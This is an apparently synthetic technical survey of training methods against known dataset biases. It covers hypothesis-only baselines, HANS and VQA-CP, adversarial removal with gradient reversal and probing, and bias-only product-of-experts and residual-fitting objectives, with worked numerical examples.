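# Learning objectives that remove known dataset biases: adversarial removal, invariant risk minimisation and bias-only ensembles

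## Known biases in training data and what was understood by 2018

A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new inputs, often learns to rely on a feature that is associated with the label in its training data but not in data from other sources. It then scores well on test data from the same source as the training data and badly on data from elsewhere. Since the mid-2010s, machine learning researchers have proposed debiasing methods, which try to prevent this failure during training when the designer already knows something about the feature.

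A *spurious* feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in later data. A *core* feature keeps its relation to the label wherever the model will be used. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives the usual example. Most training photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so the background predicts the animal in training but fails for a cow photographed in a desert. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions.

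Much of the early work used natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral to another (the hypothesis). The two main datasets were SNLI, from Stanford, with about 549,000 training pairs, and the more varied MultiNLI (MNLI), with about 393,000. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The quickest way to write a contradiction is to negate the premise, so "not" came to predict contradiction.

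He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, put this formally. They split an input x into a biased part b(x) and a part g(x) that carries the true effect of the label y, and assume that the two parts are independent given y. With p for probabilities in the training data and q for probabilities in the later data,

p(g(x) | y) = q(g(x) | y), but p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x)).

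The word "not" may be just as common later as it was before. Only its relation to the label changes.

The definition requires a judgement about which relations will hold later, and researchers disagree about it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. They include the correlation between "amazing" and a positive film review, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" also appears in sarcasm and under negation. They grant that the word is useful to anyone who only wants to sort reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, treat sentiment words as part of what a sentiment task measures, and so not as a bias. Both positions fit the facts, because whether a feature is spurious depends on the data the designer expects, although both treat "not"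 in NLI as spurious.

### Why ordinary training uses the feature

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training examples and minimises the average loss over them. This average does not distinguish legitimate predictive features from those that predict the label only because of how the data was collected.

Nagarajan and colleagues sort earlier explanations of why classifiers rely on spurious features into two kinds. In the first, the core feature only partly predicts the label, so a classifier needs the extra information in the spurious feature to reach the highest accuracy. In the second, known as simplicity bias, both features predict the label, but the spurious one is easier to learn, so gradient descent leads the classifier to rely on it. They then show that classifiers can still rely on the spurious feature when neither explanation applies. They trained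 a linear classifier to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with an added two-valued "background" feature, in a setting where the digit alone determined the class. As they raised the correlation between background and class in training, accuracy fell steadily on test data with the correlation flipped. They attribute this to two kinds of imbalance, geometric and statistical, that the correlation creates among the training points, and prove that without them linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature in such easy tasks.

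In later theoretical work, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of network training, that a network learns a spurious feature faster in the early stages if the feature is both frequent and stronger than the core feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures the resulting reliance on spurious features by joining the spurious part of one example to the core part of an unrelated one, then computing the covariance between the model's output and the first example's label. The covariance is zero for a model that ignores the spurious part. As it rises, so does the loss on out-of-distribution data, where the two parts vary independently.

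Collecting more data the same way does not reduce the bias. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as drawing examples from an unbiased pool with two equally common labels. Whenever a given word appears with the "wrong" label, the writer discards the example with probability r and draws again. Among the surviving examples with that word, the share with the favoured label is 1/(2 − r), which rises from one half when r is zero towards one as r approaches one. This share does not depend on the number of examples, so a larger dataset only makes the skew easier to detect.

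### Classifiers that read half the input

The clearest evidence of the problem came from a very simple test. If a task requires comparing two sentences, a classifier given only one of them should do little better than always guessing the most common label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave an off-the-shelf text classifier only the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label, and 53.9% of MNLI, compared with 35.4%. In parallel work, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. It beat the most common label on six of them and reached 69.0% on SNLI. A later study by He and colleagues used BERT, a pretrained language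 model, and got 61.8% on SNLI from hypotheses alone, compared with 34.2% for the most common label. Accuracy on SNLI varies with the classifier and its training, but it stays far above guessing.

Gururangan and colleagues also looked for the words responsible for the bias. "Nobody", "no" and "never" were associated with contradiction, and generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" with entailment. Neutral hypotheses tended to add a modifier ("tall", "sad") or a reason. They could trace some of this to a single worked example in the instructions to SNLI's writers, where the entailed hypothesis described animals outdoors and the neutral one described puppies running "to catch a stick".

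These results do not prove that a model given both sentences uses the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs it got wrong. The best of three leading NLI models scored 93.4% on the "easy" SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the "hard" ones. Reliance on the cues would produce such a gap, though some of the hard pairs may be harder for other reasons. Ravuru and Srivastava tested directly whether models use such cues. They had a language model propose surface patterns, kept ten that correlated with MNLI labels, edited each pattern out of sentence pairs while preserving the relation between the sentences, and measured how the classifier's probabilities changed. The ten included word overlap and negation, which nobody had told the system to look for. BERT relied on nine of the patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more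 pretraining, relied on six. Neither model used one pattern that multiplied the odds of its label by ten, so a strong correlation in the data suggests, but does not prove, that a model relies on the pattern.

If anything, replacing the crowd workers with language models makes these biases worse. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions. Hypothesis-only BERT classifiers scored 86% to 96% on the model-written data, compared with 72% on the human-written pairs. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

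### Why deleting the feature fails

Removing words that correlate with a label can also remove information needed to predict it. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and its contradictory hypothesis reads "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Without "not", the hypothesis no longer contradicts the premise. He and colleagues therefore describe the bias as lying in the relation between features and labels rather than in the features themselves. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) makes the more general point that it is usually impossible to construct a view of the input that leaves out the bias and keeps everything else.

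Deleting examples instead of words can create new false cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, and so becomes a false cue against contradiction. They thought it better to balance such cues across the labels than to try to eliminate them.

### Two test sets built to expose the bias

Ordinary test sets share the bias of the training data, so measuring progress required test sets without that bias. Two of these appear in nearly all the later work.

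*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set built around word overlap. Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise, but in half of the pairs the premise does not entail the hypothesis. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". A model may assume that a premise entails anything built from its words, any unbroken run of its words, or any complete grammatical unit within it, and HANS tests all three heuristics. Each heuristic has ten templates, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template was used to generate 1,000 pairs, for 30,000 in all.

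MNLI contains little evidence against the overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise only, so a model can handle them with a separate rule about negation. The four models they trained on MNLI were nearly perfect on HANS entailment pairs but mostly scored below 10% on non-entailment pairs, where guessing gives 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object. Crowd workers scored just 76% on HANS, but their errors were evenly split between the two labels, which suggests that they were not following the heuristic.

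Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set largely fixed the problem for most of the models. This fix is limited because someone has to write examples against each heuristic, and BERT still failed on some of the templates withheld from training. HANS also remains difficult for some models larger than BERT. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a small part of MNLI. Both scored 92% to 93% on MNLI, but only 39.2% and 45.1% on the HANS pairs without entailment.

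VQA-CP comes from visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture. Models had learned to answer "2" to "how many" questions and "white" to "what color" questions while making little use of the image. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) built VQA-CP by pooling the training and validation data of an existing dataset, grouping the questions by type and correct answer, and assigning each whole group to either training or test. The most common answer to "what sport" questions is therefore "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. They also made sure that nearly all the words and answers in the test appear in training, so that a model would not fail just because it had not seen a word before.

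On the second version of the dataset, the accuracy of SAN, a widely used model, fell from 52.0% on the original split to 25.0% on the new one. The accuracy of a model given no image fell from 43.0% to 16.0%.

VQA-CP penalises reliance on a bias more than HANS does. Overlap does not predict the label in HANS, so a model that follows it scores 50%. In VQA-CP, the usual training answer is almost always wrong, and a model that always gives it scores 8.8%.

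### A worked example

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 sentence pairs, 500 are contradictions. The word "not" appears in 80% of the contradictions and 20% of the other pairs. In Gardner and colleagues' terms, this matches a writer who discards three in four of the non-contradictions that contain "not", since 1/(2 − 0.75) = 0.8. A second cue, an imperfect reading of what the sentences mean, gives the right label 75% of the time and is independent of "not" given the label. These figures keep the arithmetic easy but exaggerate how often such words appear. In MNLI, each of the five words most typical of contradiction appears in less than 8% of contradictions.

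| "Not" present | Content cue points to | Contradictions | Other pairs | Share that are contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Contradiction | 300 | 25 | 92% |
| Yes | Other | 100 | 75 | 57% |
| No | Contradiction | 75 | 100 | 43% |
| No | Other | 25 | 300 | 8% |

The most accurate predictor picks the more common label in each row, which is "contradiction" in the two rows with "not" and "other" in the two without. When the cues point to different labels, it follows the "not" cue, because "not" multiplies the odds by four and the content cue multiplies them by only three. It gets 300 + 100 + 100 + 300 = 800 pairs right, or 80%, while a predictor that uses content alone gets 750, or 75%.

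If "not" appears in half of each class in later data, the first predictor drops to 50%, while content alone still scores 75%. If the correlation reversed, as it roughly does in VQA-CP, the first predictor would score 20%. Ordinary training therefore selects a predictor that is five points more accurate on the training distribution but at least 25 points less accurate in these two cases, and no amount of further data from the same writers would change which predictor it selects.

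In the same example, deleting the 400 contradictions that contain "not" leaves the word in 100 pairs, none of them a contradiction, so it still predicts the label. Balancing the data by keeping 100 pairs for each combination of label and presence of "not" makes the word uninformative, but it discards 600 of the 1,000 pairs. With several biases to balance at once, the rarest combination soon has no pairs left.

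### What the designer can know

He and colleagues note that good performance on the later data is impossible without additional information. The pooled pairs give no reason to prefer the 75% predictor, so the designer has to supply one, which can take three forms.

Adversarial methods can use a label for the biased feature, such as whether "not" is present in each example. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict this label from the network's representation (the vector it computes before its final classifier), while reversed gradients push the network to make that impossible. Fairness researchers have done this with gender and ethnicity. In NLI, it can be enough to know which sentence carries the bias, because the adversary can predict the entailment label itself from the encoded hypothesis, as in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019).

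When marking examples is difficult, it may still be easy to build a weak model that captures the bias and little else, such as the hypothesis-only classifier. Clark and colleagues use a model given only the question type for VQA-CP, and one given only features of the shared words for HANS. Residual fitting and bias-only ensembles train the main model alongside such a weak model. The simplest version multiplies the two models' class probabilities (a product of experts). At test time, the main model is used alone.

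The designer may instead have environments, parts of the data collected under different conditions, in which the spurious feature's correlation with the label varies in strength. Invariant risk minimisation uses these to look for an invariant predictor, a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The designer does not have to name the feature. Suppose the 1,000 pairs came from two equal batches, with "not" in 90% of the contradictions and 10% of the other pairs in one batch, and in 70% and 30% in the other. Pooling the batches produces the 80% and 20% of the example, and removes the only evidence in the data that "not" is unreliable.

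## Training against an adversary, 2015 to 2019

Adversarial training aims to learn a representation from which an adversary cannot predict the known bias. Researchers first used the method to adapt networks to new kinds of data, then to make decisions independent of gender or race, and from 2018 to counter dataset bias.

### The objective and one training step

The method trains three parts together. An encoder h turns an input x into a representation h(x), a task classifier c predicts the label y from it, and an adversary a predicts the unwanted feature z, such as whether "not" is present. If L is the prediction loss and λ is a weight that sets the trade-off, the objective is

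min over h and c, max over a, of the average of L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(a(h(x)), z).

The adversary's loss enters the objective with a minus sign, so maximising over *a* makes the adversary as accurate as possible. The encoder has to both lower the task loss and raise the adversary's loss. When λ is zero, the encoder and task classifier train as usual.

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a way to train an encoder against an adversary with standard gradient descent. They put a gradient reversal layer between the two, which leaves the representation unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass.

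In one training step, the encoder computes representations for a batch of examples, and the task classifier and the adversary both make predictions from them. Each classifier's weights then move to lower its own loss. The encoder receives the task gradient plus the reversed gradient from the adversary, so its weights move towards representations that help the task classifier and hinder the adversary.

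Suppose slightly raising one coordinate of the representation lowers the task loss at a rate of 0.5 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.3. Without the reversal layer, both gradients push the coordinate up. With reversal and λ = 1, they partly cancel, leaving an upward push of 0.2. With λ = 2, the net push is 0.1 downwards, so training sacrifices some task accuracy to raise the adversary's loss.

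Ganin and Lempitsky worked on domain adaptation. They had labelled images from one source and unlabelled images from another, and z recorded each image's source. An untrained adversary's gradients give the encoder only noise, so they raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 during training. In one experiment, the labelled images were plain handwritten digits and the test images were similar digits blended into colour photographs. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 57.5% to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on labelled images of the second kind. The method gave no improvement from plain digits to photographs of house numbers. In a later version, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the layer multiplies gradients by −1 and λ is part of the loss, so λ also scales the adversary's updates.

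### From domains to protected attributes

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) trained the adversary to predict a sensitive attribute, such as gender, instead of the source of the data. Edwards and Storkey wanted a classifier to give the favourable decision equally often in both groups. Deleting the attribute from the input does not achieve this, because other variables correlate with the attribute.

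A representation that is the same for every input would defeat any adversary, so the objective needs terms that force the encoder to keep some information. Edwards and Storkey used the task loss and a loss for failing to reconstruct the input. They tested the method on census records, predicting income with gender as the attribute to remove, and on hospital records, predicting readmission with race as the attribute to remove. It balanced accuracy and equal treatment better than an earlier method based on clustering, across most of the trade-offs they tried.

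*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes two versions of adversarial training in which the adversary receives the network's final prediction. In the marginal version, the adversary receives nothing else, and the goal is to make the prediction independent of the attribute. In the label-conditional version, the adversary also receives the true label, and the goal is independence among examples with the same label.

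Their proof that these goals are reachable uses entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. If the prediction carries any information about z, the best possible adversary can get its loss below the entropy of z. So if the best possible adversary cannot do this, the prediction is independent of z. In the label-conditional version, the threshold is the entropy of z once the label is known.

In a toy experiment, the inputs were the protected variable r and a noisy measurement u, which depended on r. Ordinary logistic regression gave both inputs a weight of about 0.7. After marginal adversarial training, u had a weight of 0.6 and r a weight of −0.6. The predictor had become independent of r by subtracting r from u, so it still needed r as an input.

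### Why chance accuracy can be the wrong target

This matters for dataset bias because a core feature and a spurious feature that both predict the label usually predict each other too. In the running example, "not" appears in 80% of the contradictions and 20% of the other pairs. A representation that holds only the content cue does not encode "not", but the two are still correlated. The cue indicates contradiction in 500 pairs, 325 of which contain "not", and no contradiction in the other 500, 325 of which lack it. An adversary that guesses "not" is present exactly when the cue indicates contradiction is therefore right 65% of the time.

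Improving the core feature, here the content cue, makes this problem worse. If the content cue is right a share q of the time, the adversary's accuracy is 0.2 + 0.6q. This is 80% when the cue is always right, and falls to 50% only when q is one half and the cue is no better than chance. Requiring chance accuracy from the adversary therefore penalises the feature the designer wants to keep.

As in the toy experiment, a predictor can meet the marginal target by using the biased feature in reverse. To meet the target, it must label the same number of pairs as contradictions with "not" as without. One way is to follow the content cue when "not" is absent, which gives 175 contradictions, and to label as contradictions only 175 of the 325 pairs with "not" whose content points to contradiction. This predictor scores 62% on the training distribution, the highest score possible using only these two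 cues while meeting the target. Content alone scores 75%. If "not" later appears in half of each class, this predictor scores 69% and content alone still scores 75%.

Giving the adversary the label removes the problem in this example. Among contradictions, "not" appears in 80% of the pairs, whatever the content cue indicates. An adversary that knows the label is therefore already 80% accurate, and the content cue does not improve its accuracy, so training does not penalise the predictor for using that cue. A predictor that follows "not" would raise the adversary's accuracy to 100%. This works because the two cues are independent given the label, which He and colleagues also assumed when they defined the bias. If that assumption fails, the label-conditional version can also penalise core features, and later researchers used causal models to decide which independence condition to impose.

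The label-conditional version can also work on real data. Zhang and colleagues used it to predict income from census records, with sex as the attribute. The gap between men and women fell from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5 in false positive rates, and from 8.3 to 1.1 in false negative rates. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. Some of the narrowing came from making more errors on men, whose false negative rate rose from 36.7% to 43.5%, close to the rate for women, which hardly changed.

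### Adversaries that predict the task label

In visual question answering, as in NLI, the adversary can try to predict the task label from one part of the input, so nobody has to annotate individual biased features.

In *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018) attached such an adversary to the question encoder of two existing models. They also added a term that rewards the question encoder when the adversary is uncertain and the full model, which sees the image, is confident. The table gives accuracy on the standard split of the data and on VQA-CP, a re-split in which the common answers differ between training and test.

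| Model | VQA-CP, all questions | VQA-CP, yes/no | VQA-CP, other than yes/no and number | Standard split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 25.0% | 38.4% | 21.7% | 52.4% |
| SAN with adversary | 27.2% | 54.5% | 16.3% | 52.2% |
| SAN with adversary and confidence term | 33.3% | 56.7% | 26.0% | 52.3% |
| UpDn | 39.7% | 42.3% | 46.1% | 63.5% |
| UpDn with adversary | 40.1% | 42.3% | 46.3% | 60.5% |
| UpDn with adversary and confidence term | 41.2% | 65.5% | 35.5% | 62.8% |

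The adversary alone helped little. Adding the confidence term raised SAN by eight points over the original model, but UpDn, a stronger model that attends to detected objects, gained only 1.4 points. UpDn's small overall gain combines a 23-point improvement on yes/no questions with a loss of almost 11 points on the open-ended questions in the "other" column. The overall gains are somewhat optimistic because VQA-CP has no validation set and Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported the best-performing weights from a small search.

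Accuracy on open-ended questions plausibly drops because the adversary removes useful information from the question encoding. A question's wording legitimately narrows down the answer, since "what color" calls for a colour, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that a large λ can strip out even this information. Conditioning the adversary on the label does not help, because the label is also the adversary's target.

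For NLI, *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* derives a similar objective from probability theory. Instead of predicting the label y from the premise P and hypothesis H, one can ask how probable the premise is given the hypothesis and the label. A model that ignores the premise cannot do well at this. By Bayes' rule,

log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H).

If the middle term is constant, training should raise the first term, the usual NLI objective, and lower the last, which measures how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label. A hypothesis-only adversary estimates the last term, and gradient reversal lowers it.

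In one artificial task, two strings match if they start with the same letter, and every matching pair in the training data has an extra "c" in the hypothesis. An ordinary network learned to rely on the "c" and scored 50% once it was removed. With strong enough reversal, the network scored 100%. The "c" has no other use in this task, so removing it loses no useful information. In English, a hypothesis encoder that hid every word associated with a label would also lose negations that the task needs, which could not be recovered from the premise.

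Results on real data were modest. The same group trained InferSent, a network that encodes the two sentences separately, on SNLI and tested it on 12 other test sets. The adversary improved accuracy on nine, but eight of those gains were below two points. The group also chose the settings for each test set using labelled development data from that set. Accuracy on SNLI itself fell by 1.1 points on average. With stronger settings, the gain on SICK, another dataset of sentence pairs, grew from 1.8 points to 11, but the baseline accuracy was only 25.6%.

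Accuracy on the "hard" SNLI pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, fell from 68.0% to 66.3%, and to 63.8% with stronger settings. If reliance on the hypothesis were the main obstacle, removing it should have raised accuracy. The hard pairs may contain biases of their own, or the adversary may have removed useful information about the hypothesis along with the bias. The second explanation fits the problem with "not", but the experiment does not confirm it.

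The group also tried a method without a separate adversary. They paired some hypotheses with random premises and reversed the gradient whenever the network still predicted the original label. The gains were larger, up to 31 points on SICK, but occurred on only five test sets, and SNLI accuracy fell by 11.2 points on average.

### Attributes recovered after training

Most of these papers tested whether the network did better on new data. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, instead tested whether the adversary had removed the information about the demographic attribute. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, which they call an attacker, to predict the attribute from the encoder's output. The more general term for such a classifier is a probe.

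Their data were Twitter messages. One task was to predict whether a message was positive or negative, based on emojis that they had removed from the text. The other was to predict whether it mentioned another user. The attributes were the author's gender, age group and race, which was inferred from dialect and location. Each training set had about 160,000 messages, balanced so that both task labels were equally common, both attribute values were equally common, and neither the label nor the attribute predicted the other. Guessing therefore gives 50% accuracy, and the content cue problem of the running example does not arise.

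The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, and the probe had the same architecture as the adversary. During training, the adversary's accuracy dropped to around 50% and stayed there in every setting, but the probes were more accurate.

| Task and attribute | Probe without adversarial training | Probe after adversarial training | Task accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
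| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training cut the probe's accuracy above chance by over half for race in the sentiment task, but by only about a sixth for gender. In the sentiment task, the adversary scored 49.0% and the probe 56.0% on the same data. On 166,000 messages that neither the encoder nor the adversary had seen, the probe reached 59.7%. Probes also recovered the attributes from the training messages, so overfitting does not explain the gap.

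Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. Larger adversaries helped for gender and age but not for race in the sentiment task. Using five adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, while using two raised it slightly. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed an attribute completely. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) later applied multiple adversaries to NLI.

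They also repeated the sentiment experiment with race and sentiment correlated, so that each sentiment class was 80% one group. They trained and tested the probes on balanced data, because a probe on the skewed data could have scored well by predicting race from sentiment alone. Adversarial training reduced the probe's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%. Using five adversaries reduced it to 58.6%, while every larger single adversary left more information about race than the standard one. This setting is the closest to dataset bias, and it left the most information about race in the sentiment task.

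Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, checked their own method by training a new classifier on the frozen hypothesis encoder. The adversary had performed badly during training, as intended, but the new classifier did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. They also looked at ten words strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI, such as "sleeping" and "nobody". With the adversary at one of its stronger settings, the share of contradiction predictions for hypotheses containing these words fell for four words, rose for three and did not change for three.

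### Why a defeated adversary does not prove removal

An adversary's failure during training shows only that one classifier, with its weights at that moment, cannot predict the attribute from the current representation. Suppose an encoder stores the attribute in one coordinate as +1 or −1. The adversary learns which sign means what, the encoder swaps the signs, and the adversary is wrong every time until it relearns. If this repeats, the adversary's accuracy averages about 50%, but a new classifier trained on the final encoder's output recovers the attribute perfectly. Real encoders may not behave this simply, but the reversed gradient trains them to increase the current adversary's error, whether or not doing so removes the attribute.

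The theoretical guarantees do not cover this case. Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes an adversary that has reached the best achievable loss. Edwards and Storkey bound the difference in decision rates between two groups by the difference that the best classifier in some class can find, and *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) gives a similar bound for an optimal adversary. Edwards and Storkey call it unrealistic to train the adversary to its optimum at every step. In practice the adversary may be much weaker than the best one, and then its failure to distinguish the groups does not limit the difference in decision rates.

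For the same reason, Ramakrishnan and colleagues' evidence of removal is weak. They report that their question-only model scored 13.9% on the training questions, compared with 24.8% for one given an ordinary model's encodings. But the 13.9% comes from the adversary that the encoder had learned to defeat, and they did not report what a newly trained one could recover. Even a probe that fails gives only a lower bound on the remaining information, since a probe with a different architecture or more data might succeed.

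A successful probe also does not show that the task classifier uses the information the probe found. Belinkov and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier on an encoder with random, frozen weights, and it scored 63.3%, compared with 34.3% for the most common label. The encoder had learned no bias, but the pretrained word vectors at its input carried enough information for the classifier to reach that score. Adversarial training had not changed those vectors either. Probe accuracy is therefore a good test of whether information has been removed, but a poor measure of how much a model relies on it. Accuracy on data where the correlation does not hold, as in VQA-CP, measures reliance more directly.

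### Gender in image classifiers

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, applied probes to image recognition and used a better reference point than chance. They trained one classifier to guess the gender of the person in a photograph from the correct labels alone, such as the objects in the picture, and another to guess it from a model's predicted labels. Because models make mistakes, they randomly corrupted the correct labels until these were as inaccurate as the model's. Any gender information in the predictions beyond that in the corrupted labels counts as amplification. In the running example, the association between "not" and contradiction that is already in the labels would not count as amplification.

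On COCO, a dataset of everyday objects, gender could be predicted 70.5% of the time from the model's output and 60.5% of the time from labels with the same level of error, an amplification of 9.9 points after rounding. On imSitu, a dataset of actions, the amplification was 20.5 points. Balancing the data so that men and women appeared about equally often with each label did not reduce the amplification, which was 10.4 points on COCO and 21.6 on imSitu. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns the association from unlabelled features. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, and more often with women than with men, a model that uses children to recognise cooking will link cooking to women even when the cooking labels are balanced.

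This limits any method that needs a label for each biased feature, including the balancing described for "not". An adversary that predicts gender does not need labels for the features that reveal it. It reduced amplification to 4.6 points on COCO and 6.6 on imSitu when attached to the last convolutional layer. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points. Blacking out the people reduced amplification less on both datasets and lowered F1 by about 12 and 17 points. Adversarial training reduced the association but did not remove it, since gender could still be predicted from the trained models 64.9% and 62.7% of the time.

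### Unstable training

Nearly everyone who used these methods had trouble training them. Edwards and Storkey explain that the encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor. Zhang and colleagues call the method "often touchy". Their label-conditional training tended to drift towards the marginal target until they steadily increased the adversary's weight during training and reduced the step size to match.

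An adversary that is too strong can also keep the model from learning its main task. With λ at 5, the accuracy of Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment classifier never rose above 50%, and with ten adversaries the model failed to learn the main task. The accuracy of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' SAN model on VQA-CP began to fall once the adversary's weight passed about 0.2, and had dropped sharply by 0.35. Adding their confidence term considerably widened the range of usable weights.

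Changing the training schedule can help more than strengthening the adversary. In *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records*, Friedrich, Köhn and colleagues (2019) sought to share encoded medical text without revealing names and other identifying details. Their adversaries were trained to distinguish pairs of sequences that came from the same sentence from pairs that differed in one identifying word. With gradient reversal and joint training, the adversary appeared to fail, but after 20 more rounds of training on the frozen encoder it was right over 80% of the time.

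They then alternated between training the encoder and training the adversary, freezing one while the other learned. They also stopped training the encoder to maximise the adversary's loss and instead trained it to bring that loss to the level of random guessing, which removes the reward for making the adversary confidently wrong. When the differing word was one of the original's 500 nearest neighbours by word vector, the adversary stayed at chance through 50 more rounds of training on the frozen encoder. With 1,000 neighbours, training never stabilised, and the retrained adversary could again tell the sentences apart.

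## Residual fitting and ensembles with a bias-only model, 2019

Adversarial training is meant to keep the bias out of the representation. In 2019, three groups working in parallel instead changed the loss so that a model could no longer reduce it much by learning the bias. He and colleagues called their method DRiFt, for "Debias by Residual Fitting", and Clark and colleagues called theirs the bias product. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson kept the older name, product of experts, in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019).

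Clark et al. and He et al. both train in two stages. They first train a bias-only model to predict the label from the biased features, then freeze its weights. They then train the main model on the full input, computing the loss from the two models' combined prediction. At test time they use only the main model. Karimi Mahabadi et al. instead train both models at once, and stop the bias-only model's loss from updating any encoder that the two share.

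Any predictor can serve as the bias-only model if it does well on the training data but is expected to fail on other data. He et al. tried three for NLI. The first was BERT given only the hypothesis. The second saw both sentences as unordered bags of words. The third used handcrafted features, such as which words the sentences share and whether the hypothesis contains "not". The three models scored 52.5%, 66.1% and 65.4% respectively on MNLI, all far above the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

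### Deriving the product

Clark and colleagues justify the combination with two applications of Bayes' rule. As before, b(x) is the biased part of the input and g(x) the part whose relation to the label holds everywhere. Applying the rule with g(x) held fixed gives

p(y | x) ∝ p(y | g(x)) · p(b(x) | y, g(x)).

If the two parts are independent given the label, the last factor is just p(b(x) | y). A second application turns this into p(y | b(x)) · p(b(x)) / p(y). Since p(b(x)) is the same for every label, it disappears when the probabilities are normalised, which leaves

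p(y | x) ∝ p(y | g(x)) · p(y | b(x)) / p(y).

Ordinary training estimates the left side, and the bias-only model estimates p(y | b(x)). If the product of the bias-only model and the main model fits the left side, the main model must supply the remaining factor, which is the predictor the designer wants.

In practice, all three groups leave out the class prior p(y) and multiply only the two models' probabilities. The main model then learns p(y | g(x)) / p(y), which treats all labels as equally common. This makes no difference in MNLI, where the labels are balanced. For visual question answering, Clark and colleagues wanted to remove the prior anyway. Leaving out the prior would reduce accuracy on a task where one label covered 90% of cases in both training and later use.

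Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use the same independence assumption to write a trained classifier's log-odds as the sum of two terms. The first depends only on the content and includes the class prior. The second is log p(s | y = 1) − log p(s | y = 0), where s is the value of the spurious feature. They apply this result to already trained language models by averaging predictions over edited copies of an input that differ in s.

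### Residual fitting gives the same objective

He et al. worked with scores instead of probabilities. A frozen biased classifier gives each label a score, the main model adds its own, and the loss depends on the sum. The main model therefore fits the residual, the part of the target that the biased classifier misses.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, this is the bias product. A classifier turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them, and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Writing p_s for the biased classifier's probabilities and p_d for the main model's, the combined prediction is p_a(y | x) ∝ p_s(y | x) · p_d(y | x). Up to a constant, training maximises the sum over examples of

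log p_d(y | x) − log Σ_k p_s(k | x) p_d(k | x).

The first term is the ordinary objective. The second favours predictions that overlap little with those of the biased classifier.

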